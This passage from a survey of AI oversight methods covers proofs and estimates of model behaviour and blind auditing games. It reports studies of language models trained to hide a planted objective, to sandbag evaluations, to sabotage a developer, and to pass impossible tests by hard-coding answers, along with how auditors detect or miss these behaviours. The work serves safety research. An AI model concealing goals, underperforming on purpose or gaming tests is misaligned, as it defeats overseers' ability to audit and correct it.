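The same construction applies to several tasks that an overseer might want to automate. A program that always found the shortest exact list of rules for "yes" would solve the puzzle, because the list is empty when the network never outputs "yes". A program would also solve it if it could always tell whether the rule "the answer is always no" is correct, or whether an empty circuit matches the whole network on every input.

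Researchers in rule extraction have discussed this limit since Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996) analyzed the worst-case complexity of exact extraction. Tickle and colleagues, including Golea, took up the results in their 1998 revision of the taxonomy. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studied how hard it is to check rules already extracted, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursued automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

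Worst-case hardness is a weaker obstacle than the limit on queries. Every query method fails on a hidden pattern of 60 inputs, whereas the hardness of satisfiability means only that a method with access to the weights will be slow on some networks. The toy network was easy for such a method, and a particular trained network might be too.

### Compact proofs

A partial guarantee can require much less calculation than an exact one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of a model's internals to prove a lower limit on its accuracy with less calculation than an exact guarantee would need.

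The model was a transformer with a single attention head and no MLP blocks, trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The researchers trained 151 versions from different random starts, with an average accuracy of 99.92% over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. When they took one version apart, they found it attended most to the largest number and copied whatever it attended to. Raising a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4.

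Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number b from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that b can't be higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The analyst's interpretation determines which shortcuts the program takes. Wherever the interpretation leaves something unexplained, the program assumes the value that would lower accuracy the most. So a mistaken interpretation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.

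| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the interpretation of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up two effects | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate more of the model, with crude limits on the errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

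The second proof relies on how the model combines its parts. To show that the model is right about the sequence 5, 20, 63, 8, we only need to check simpler sequences that keep the largest number (63) and the last number (8) and contain at most one other value, here 5 or 20. This reduces the number of cases from about 64⁴ to closer to 64³.

The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% comes from a small difference in method. The cruder proof finds the worst case for two parts of the calculation separately, so it may set the same number to 5 in one part and 60 in the other, which can't happen. The better proof first moves whatever the two parts share into one of them.

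Gross and colleagues also found that better interpretations gave stronger guarantees for proofs of the same length. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on how large a number is. This is nearly true of all 151 models, and the models it fits more closely tended to get higher guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any other method. An accurate explanation gives a high guarantee, and a simple one gives a short proof. An overseer could use this grade without judging whether the explanation sounds convincing.

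The guarantee covers average accuracy, though. A proof that the model is right at least 95.3% of the time doesn't establish what it does in the other 4.7% of cases, which could include a rare dangerous output.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the way errors add up. Suppose ten parts of a model each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1. If the errors are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3 or less. But a proof has to allow for them all pointing the same way and adding up to 1. Gross and colleagues met this problem when they approximated several matrices in the attention calculation one by one. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

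### Proofs about sparse features

The researchers wrote the arguments for the four-number task by hand, which nobody could do for every behavior of a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a program could, in principle, build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to describe many layers at once. The proof tracks the largest possible gap between the model's activations and the crosscoder's version of them:

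gap after a layer ≤ K × (gap before the layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 for every layer, a gap can grow 1,024-fold over ten layers, even if no layer adds error of its own. For the small story-writing model in the paper's main experiments, the bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

Part of the new error arises when several features act on one neuron at once, because the proof treats the strongest feature as if it acted alone. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total feature activity at a neuron. Training can make an explanation easier to prove things about, since penalizing the overlap raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed the activations.

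In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask whether features stay the same when someone rewords a text. In their opening example, an auditor screens requests by reading a model's most active features. A request about culturing a pathogen activates features for pathogens, so the auditor blocks it. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about eight or nine of an autoencoder's top 20 features in place.

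Such attacks can show that an explanation is fragile but not that it is robust. For that, Ladner and Althoff use a modern form of range analysis. They define a region of activations around a sentence, meant to cover its rewordings, and look for the smallest δ for which they can prove that

|model(h) − replacement(h)| ≤ δ for every h in the region

where the comparison covers every number in the layer's output. For GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. This wasn't just an effect of overcautious proofs, because attacks found larger real gaps there too.

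Retraining one autoencoder with this test in mind cut the certified gap by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove that features would survive rewording for only two or three of the top 20. They attribute this mainly to the model, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases where one word was replaced with a synonym. An explanation that stayed the same while the model's behavior changed would be less faithful.

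Ladner and Althoff's guarantees cover one layer at a time. Current verifiers can't propagate a region from the input text through a full language model, so they construct the region separately at each layer from the activations of reworded sentences. The result proves that an autoencoder or transcoder is close to part of the model in a stated region, but it doesn't prove anything about what the model will write.

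### Estimating the chance of a rare output

For many decisions, an overseer could accept a good estimate instead of a proof, but random sampling doesn't provide a good estimate for very rare events. With n samples, an event much rarer than 1 in n almost never appears, so the estimate is zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. This matters because deployed models may process far more inputs than anyone tests, including some from people trying to cause a failure.

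*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate these probabilities better than random sampling does. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or Spanish words. For each combination of model and text, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranked first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens.

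Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the samples, then corrects the estimate for that change. To estimate how often unit B of the toy network fires, a tester could switch each of inputs 11 to 20 on 90% of the time instead of half the time. All ten are then on in 35% of samples. Each of those samples is weighted by (0.5/0.9)¹⁰ = 0.0028, and 0.35 × 0.0028 gives the right answer, about 1 in 1,024. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to choose which tokens to make more common. One version chose each token independently and worked better on the smaller models. The other changed a text one token at a time to account for how tokens interact, and worked better on the larger models.

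Their other approach uses the activations just before the model's output. It splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into over 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real sample did. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

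Both versions of importance sampling beat the recombination method, and all three beat random sampling. In his talk, Hilton says that black-box methods are ahead for now, but concedes that the label is somewhat arbitrary because importance sampling used gradients. Importance sampling mixes black-box and white-box methods, and it produces actual inputs that trigger the rare output, so an overseer can run them to confirm the finding.

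Importance sampling fails to estimate the probability of a rare output when nobody can find an input that produces it. If a model outputs the hash of its input, a tester has no practical way to find an input whose hash begins with 60 zero bits. But someone who knows that the model computes a hash can treat the output bits as random and estimate the probability as 2⁻⁶⁰.

The experiments were far from realistic in other ways. The tokens in each text were independent of one another, and the rare event was a single token, which a developer could block. Dangerous behavior by a deployed model would usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

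### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* argues that knowledge of a network's structure should make such estimates possible in general. The center, a research organization where Hilton works, wants to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe detector goes off only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

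10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Seeing it happen would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about a million samples each, or 3 million in total. That is a rough minimum, because a million samples have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event. But even a hundred times as many would be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Sampling each condition separately would give the same results in both cases, so the estimate is only as reliable as the explanation of the network's structure behind it.

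For the toy network, an estimate of this kind requires no samples. Unit B fires only when ten independent inputs are all on. Each is on half the time, so B fires with probability (1/2)¹⁰. Fewer than two of inputs 1 to 3 are on in half of all cases. The "2 of 3" surrogate is wrong when both conditions hold, which happens 1 time in 2,048. Finding this error reliably by querying the network took 6,134 queries.

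The matching sampling principle is the center's conjecture that such methods can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network design, there should be an algorithm that takes a network's weights, an explanation and a tolerance ε. It should take no longer, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network, and satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

which is the error one expects from 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the algorithm has to compete with 10,000 samples. The explanation must not be much longer than the list of weights. It also can't just state the answer, because in the full version of the principle the algorithm has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

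The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term the center can't yet define formally. Informally, it means that the algorithm's estimates must never rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n yes/no values as input, and a simple analysis of its structure predicts an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone tries. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because the tests cover only a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and nothing in the structural analysis justifies extending the result to the others. This is useful if a model might behave well only when it is being tested.

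The center expects these explanations to be formal objects that may be as large as the network and as hard for a person to understand, unlike a list of rules or a labeled circuit. Their output is an estimate, not a proof. An overseer would have to base trust in the algorithm on its record on other networks or on a theorem about its average error.

### Random networks, and what is still missing

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the principle for one class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. These are ordinary feedforward networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

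The method passes a description of the activations from layer to layer, much as Thrun's method passes ranges. For example, if a single unit's total follows a standard bell curve and the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. For a whole layer, the method tracks quantities called cumulants, which describe the average of each unit, how pairs of units vary together and, if there is time, how larger groups do. Ignoring the larger groups causes little error in wide random networks, because their activations stay close to a bell curve.

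For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the method can reach error ε in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The method is therefore faster by a factor proportional to n. The proof assumes a fairly small ε and polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used the more common ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

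Measured in arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, and 10 to over 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. In actual running time, the method was often slower than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimized.

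The advantage was greatest for rare events. In one test, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. It estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error below 30%, and did better than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. In Wu and Hilton's tests on language models two years earlier, methods that searched for inputs had done better. Random networks are easier because they have no learned structure for the method to miss.

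Training can make the joint behavior of a large group of units important, and the method discards information about that behavior. The center compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, with the extension to trained networks as the step still to be completed. It has made partial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. The problem is also open for very deep networks and for narrow ones, even when the weights are random.

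Another gap is that no formula describes real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, suggests learning about the inputs from samples while still analyzing the model from its weights. It argues that training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, whereas nobody has shaped the world's questions that way. It also says the center has spent little time on the technical questions involved.

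It may also be impossible to find the necessary explanation in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an overseer with white-box access could learn no more than one with black-box access. The center proposes recording structure as training creates it, which it hopes will take no more computation than the training itself. An overseer would then need access to the training run, which white-box access to the finished model does not provide.

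## Which kind of evidence finds more planted flaws in blind tests?

Proofs and mechanistic estimates don't yet work for the large trained models that overseers most need to judge, but researchers can still compare decompositional and behavioral evidence by experiment. They train a flaw into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the auditors find it. In most of these tests, auditors who could only query the model found at least as many flaws as auditors who could also use its internals. But the results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw and on who used the tools.

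### How a blind test works

Suppose the toy network should output yes only when at least two of inputs 1 to 3 are on, and a researcher plants a flaw by adding unit B, which makes the network wrongly output yes when inputs 11 to 20 are all on. One auditor can only submit inputs, while another can also read the weights. Reporting the planted flaw counts as a hit, and reporting that the network relies on input 4 counts as a false alarm. Because the researcher knows the right answer, reports can be scored on whether they are correct rather than on how plausible they sound.

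The auditors should also receive some models without a flaw, because otherwise someone who calls every model flawed would get a perfect score. A tool's success rate also means little by itself, because if a model describes its flaw to anyone who asks, an auditor with a white-box tool will find it even if the tool doesn't help. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. Researchers can address it by testing the same auditor with and without the tool and measuring the difference, which they call the tool's uplift.

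### Teams of people

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to please the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four blinded teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one successful method, which was to inspect which sparse-autoencoder features were active. But Marks, Treutlein and colleagues also introduced a behavioral technique, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The number of successful teams therefore doesn't show which kind of evidence was responsible.

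In a later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors examined five models, two of which performed below their real ability on certain tests. The team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to the models' activations. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

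The probes pointed to one of the underperforming models but also raised false alarms. Training the models was the most useful technique, although it improved some harmless models too. Several other methods based on internals looked promising after the game, when the team knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that those methods would have won the game, since the team could no longer be misled in the same way.

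Concealment probably explains part of the difficulty. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

An overseer can train a model's weights as well as read them, and training was useful in the sandbagging game. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes retraining a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviors that random queries could easily miss, and the tester didn't need to know what triggers them. Nobody has yet compared the method with other ways of auditing.

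### AuditBench

People can't repeat a blind test once they know the answer, so researchers have started to use language models as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors. AuditBench repeats such audits on a larger scale, with 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

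Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one model favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behavior. The milder training gave them evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger training also penalized revealing answers. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

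The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each tool, or 896 in all.

Three of the black-box tools change the form of the query. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with words the auditor chooses. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the chat format. User sampling, the technique from the 2025 game, makes the model write the user's message. Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results to the auditor.

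| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

There were five white-box tools. Sparse autoencoders listed active features, and the logit lens translated a middle layer's activations into the words they favored. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, described them in sentences. The other two tools steered the model, meaning that they added a chosen pattern to its activations while it wrote. One steered toward honesty and the other toward admitting a hidden behavior. The average effect of the five depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

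| How the model learned the behavior | Training against disclosure | Average change in success from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Over all 56 models, these changes nearly cancel out. Honesty steering caused much of the decrease. Without it, the other four tools would have raised the success rate by about 3 points on average, far less than the 16 to 22 points that the scaffolded black-box tools added.

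The black-box gains were uneven too. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned from documents, possibly because it prompts a model for the kind of text the model was trained on. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points. An overseer rarely knows which of the 56 models a real model resembles, so the 58.0% isn't an estimate of how often such audits would succeed in practice.

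The tools also differed in which behaviors they revealed. In the version that learned from documents and had the milder training, the agent found the model's skepticism about proposals to regulate AI in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone. Sparse features concerning AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the scaffolded tools. For the model that favored Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it.

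Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, and an auditor succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right. The success rates therefore measure how often an auditor finds a planted flaw, but not how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none.

### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce accurate evidence without helping the auditor who uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their records of the audits suggest several reasons for it.

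The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. It also wasted prefilling on opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions worked better largely because they didn't depend on the agent's initiative.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those. Petri, a program that holds test conversations and summarizes them, also distracted the agent. With these summaries available, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and its success rate fell to 30.9%.

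In other cases the agent saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote code that passed impossible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A good clue was that sparse features for the input and output formats of programming contests were active in this model. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for hard-coded answers. The agent also misread behavioral evidence. Petri's summaries described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

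A low score for a white-box tool may partly reflect the skill of the agent using it. A better auditor might get more from the same features, although it might also ask better questions in chat. A fair comparison requires an auditor that uses every tool in the same way.

### The same auditor with different evidence

Pando comes close to such a comparison by fixing the auditor's procedure. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model learned a randomly chosen decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. The auditor saw the model's answers in ten random cases and the output of at most one tool. One language model turned this evidence into a written rule, and another applied the rule to 90 new cases. The score measured how closely the rule's answers matched the original model's on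 those cases.

The researchers also controlled what the models wrote about themselves. A third of the models had learned to state their true rule, a third to state a false rule based on other facts, and a third had no training in explanation.

| Evidence given to the auditor | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
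| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus sparse features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus a traced circuit | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The models' own explanations were the best evidence when they were truthful. Otherwise, relevance patching, a refined way of calculating gradients, helped most. Sparse features and circuits did not reliably help. Gradient methods combine decompositional and behavioral approaches, so in this test the internals helped when a method used them to relate inputs to outputs, but not when it described what the activations contained.

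Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each method gave the facts to find the reason. Whether the model's rule used a fact explained 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but 2% or less for the sparse-feature methods and the logit lens. The scores from those other methods mostly reflected other things, such as which fact was being scored. A feature for "color" can be active because the input mentions a color, even if the color has no effect on the decision.

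The advantage of relevance patching grew to about 10 points when the auditor saw only three answers, so white-box access can make up for a shortage of queries. But the auditor in Pando couldn't choose its queries. An auditor with ordinary black-box access could change one fact at a time to see which ones affect the answer. Pando doesn't test whether gradients would still help such an auditor.

### An audit of clinical models

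Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, let the auditor choose its own queries. They used records from a trial of about 19,000 stroke patients to train eight models that predict death or disability. The models were of four kinds, from logistic regression to neural networks. From each one they made three flawed copies:

- One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, such as women with a particular loss of vision.
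- One reversed the effect of a known risk factor, such as age.
- One had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

Most of these flaws were large. The first kind lowered the log-odds by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, which could run calculations and query the audited model but had no access to its internals. It audited each of the 32 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed copies. All three failures were on the same copy, whose reversed effect was the smallest of its kind. The three audits of each copy always agreed, so the result effectively rests on 24 cases, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate.

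GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for every model. Fidelity was high, with a mean R² of 0.976 on patients whose records were not used in training. R² is the skill score from earlier, with the model's own average output as the reference. A simpler formula that the researchers fitted for comparison scored 0.959. Fidelity was lowest for the neural networks, with a mean of 0.941. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the simpler formula, so few doctors could read them, although a program can check them.

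The auditor's other reports were less reliable. Of the 1,089 problems it listed that a program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance, usually because the effect was smaller than the required 0.25 in log-odds. Many of these were real but minor steps in models built from decision trees. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model.

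In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list. That ranking would help an overseer who already knew that the model had a serious flaw. But the auditor also listed problems in 21 of 24 audits of the clean models, and the first problem passed the check in only six of them, so an overseer who trusted the first item would have raised many false alarms. Anyone who can query the model can test each reported problem before acting on it.

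Liu and Yang wrote a script to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. It had an advantage because they programmed it with the three kinds of flaw and the risk factors to check. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also covered the three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well either would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

In six audits of the two clean neural networks, access to the weights made almost no difference to fidelity. The mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without. The sample is small and neither network had a planted flaw, so these audits don't show whether the weights help an auditor find one.

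An earlier study offers better evidence on that question. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients and planted a relationship in most of them, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 27 runs where it had the weights and all 12 where it didn't. It reported no false relationships in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship. When it had to read the raw weights without running calculations, it did well on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457.

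The weights alone can be enough to find a planted flaw in a small network. Liu and Yang cite a study of radiotherapy planning in which Claude Opus 5.5 read only the weights and identified the flaw in 16 of 18 networks. But all these networks are much smaller than a language model, and they take a short list of numbers as input, so an auditor can quickly test the effect of changing each one. The clinical flaws also affected a much larger share of inputs than the hidden triggers that query methods miss. Even the rarest flaw affected about 1% of patients.

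### Bias that input tests missed

Steering has given the clearest sign of a problem that a standard behavioral test missed. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested language models on tasks such as rating the credit risk of loan applicants. The usual test changes the applicant's stated gender and compares the ratings. The researchers instead left gender out of the application and steered the model by changing its internal representation of gender.

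They first used sentences about men and women to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to gender. For each application, they then calculated

new activations = old activations − gender component + λ × gender direction

where λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Subtracting the gender component first gives every application the same neutral starting point. The bias score is the slope of the model's output as λ changes. A slope near zero means that the rating doesn't depend on this direction.

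The table compares the two credit-scoring tests with a third, which inserted first names that are almost always female or male. A negative score means the model rated men as worse credit risks.

| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

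For Llama 3.1, the standard test found a gap of less than one percentage point, while steering suggested a much stronger dependence on gender. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the two tests found bias in opposite directions. The names test supported the steering result in both cases. It needs only black-box access, so anyone who chose the right inputs could have found the bias without looking inside the model. But the right inputs are hard to choose. When the researchers included names for which up to a tenth of bearers are of the other sex, the gap for Llama 3.1 shrank from 4.26 points to 1.26.

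This wasn't a planted-flaw test, and nobody knows the true amount of bias in these models. The scores also aren't directly comparable in size, because the steering score is a change per unit of λ, while the other tests measure a gap between two groups.

The results on race are harder to interpret. In a task about criminal trials, steering toward the Black end of a racial direction raised the conviction rate in all four models tested. Writing "a black man" instead of "a white man" in the prompt lowered it by 6 to 15 points. Cyberey and colleagues point out that steering gave more consistent results than the input tests, since directions derived from two datasets mostly agreed. But for a model trained on legal texts, the two directions gave scores of 19.7 and 4.6. An overseer can use the input test to measure directly how a model treats defendants whom the prompt describes as Black, whatever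 steering suggests about the model's internal associations.

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Training a flaw into a model can leave traces that a natural flaw wouldn't. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, with seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirk much more easily in some of these models than in others.

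Activation oracles, for example, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The quirks were also often hard to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise. The best results usually required a copy of the model from before the quirk, which an outside overseer may not have. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that measures of a planted-flaw model's realism correlate with how easily auditors can find its flaw.

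The white-box tools also worked on prompts unrelated to the quirk, such as ones that didn't mention food. An investigator that read the models' ordinary answers to such prompts almost never guessed the quirk. Activations can therefore give a clue before anyone has found the topic that brings the behavior out. However, the investigator couldn't ask its own questions, so the test didn't compare the white-box tools with an active black-box audit.

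*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) did not use planted flaws. The researchers collected unexpected behaviors from ordinary conversations and looked for causes by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function that generates random numbers. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. After the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

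They then had another language model predict whether such an edit would change the behavior. The model always had access to the original conversation, and in some runs it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders. None of these tools improved its predictions. A weak predictor probably doesn't explain this, because the result was the same with models from three companies and after an automated overnight search for better ways to use the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites this work to support its own conclusion that current tools give auditing agents no clear gains.

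Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools had done better on planted flaws because an auditor only has to notice what doesn't belong. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word in its activations even when nothing in the conversation refers to it. The cause of a natural behavior, however, is usually something in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min". The tools' output usually described both the cause and the behavior but almost never connected them. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

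The study allowed the tools only to read activations. It excluded steering and activation patching because they come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to them or to methods that trace circuits.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it in writing. A model that started underperforming on its own might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, or it might resist the auditors more cleverly.

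Blind tests of either sort can't address some questions, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Developers use white-box tools to investigate these questions, and Karvonen and colleagues argue that the tools are most valuable where no other method can check the answer. For the same reason, nobody can directly measure how often the tools give correct answers to such questions.

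## What do overseers of frontier models rely on today?

Overseers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) get only the access that a law or contract provides, whereas auditors in a blind test get whatever access the researchers choose to give them. Most of the evidence overseers use is behavioral, and its main weakness is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

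### The case for more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for letting auditors inspect a model's internals. At the time, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on queries. Casper and colleagues argued that queries give an auditor little basis for predicting how a model will behave on untested inputs and don't let the auditor examine each part of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. Casper and colleagues also considered explanations based only on queries unreliable and of little help in fixing faults.

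With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, and read its activations. Only reading activations aims at a decompositional explanation, and much of the case for access would therefore hold even if nobody could explain what a model computes. In some blind audits, retraining and gradients have helped where descriptions of activations did not.

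Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. To address developers' worry that sharing weights could lead to leaks, they suggested that auditors could run their methods through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises under a duty of confidentiality. They also asked auditors to state what access they had, because readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing that.

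Cyberey and colleagues also argue for white-box access because a developer can train a model to do well on the tests the developer expects without fixing the underlying problem. They note that Casper's paper lacks a concrete procedure, and they build one around their steering test. The auditor writes down a requirement, such as that a credit model's ratings must not depend on gender, then checks whether the average change in ratings under steering is below a threshold set for negligible changes. This turns a white-box measurement into a pass or a fail, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments with attributions suggest that a developer who knew the procedure could also train against it.

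### What European law provides

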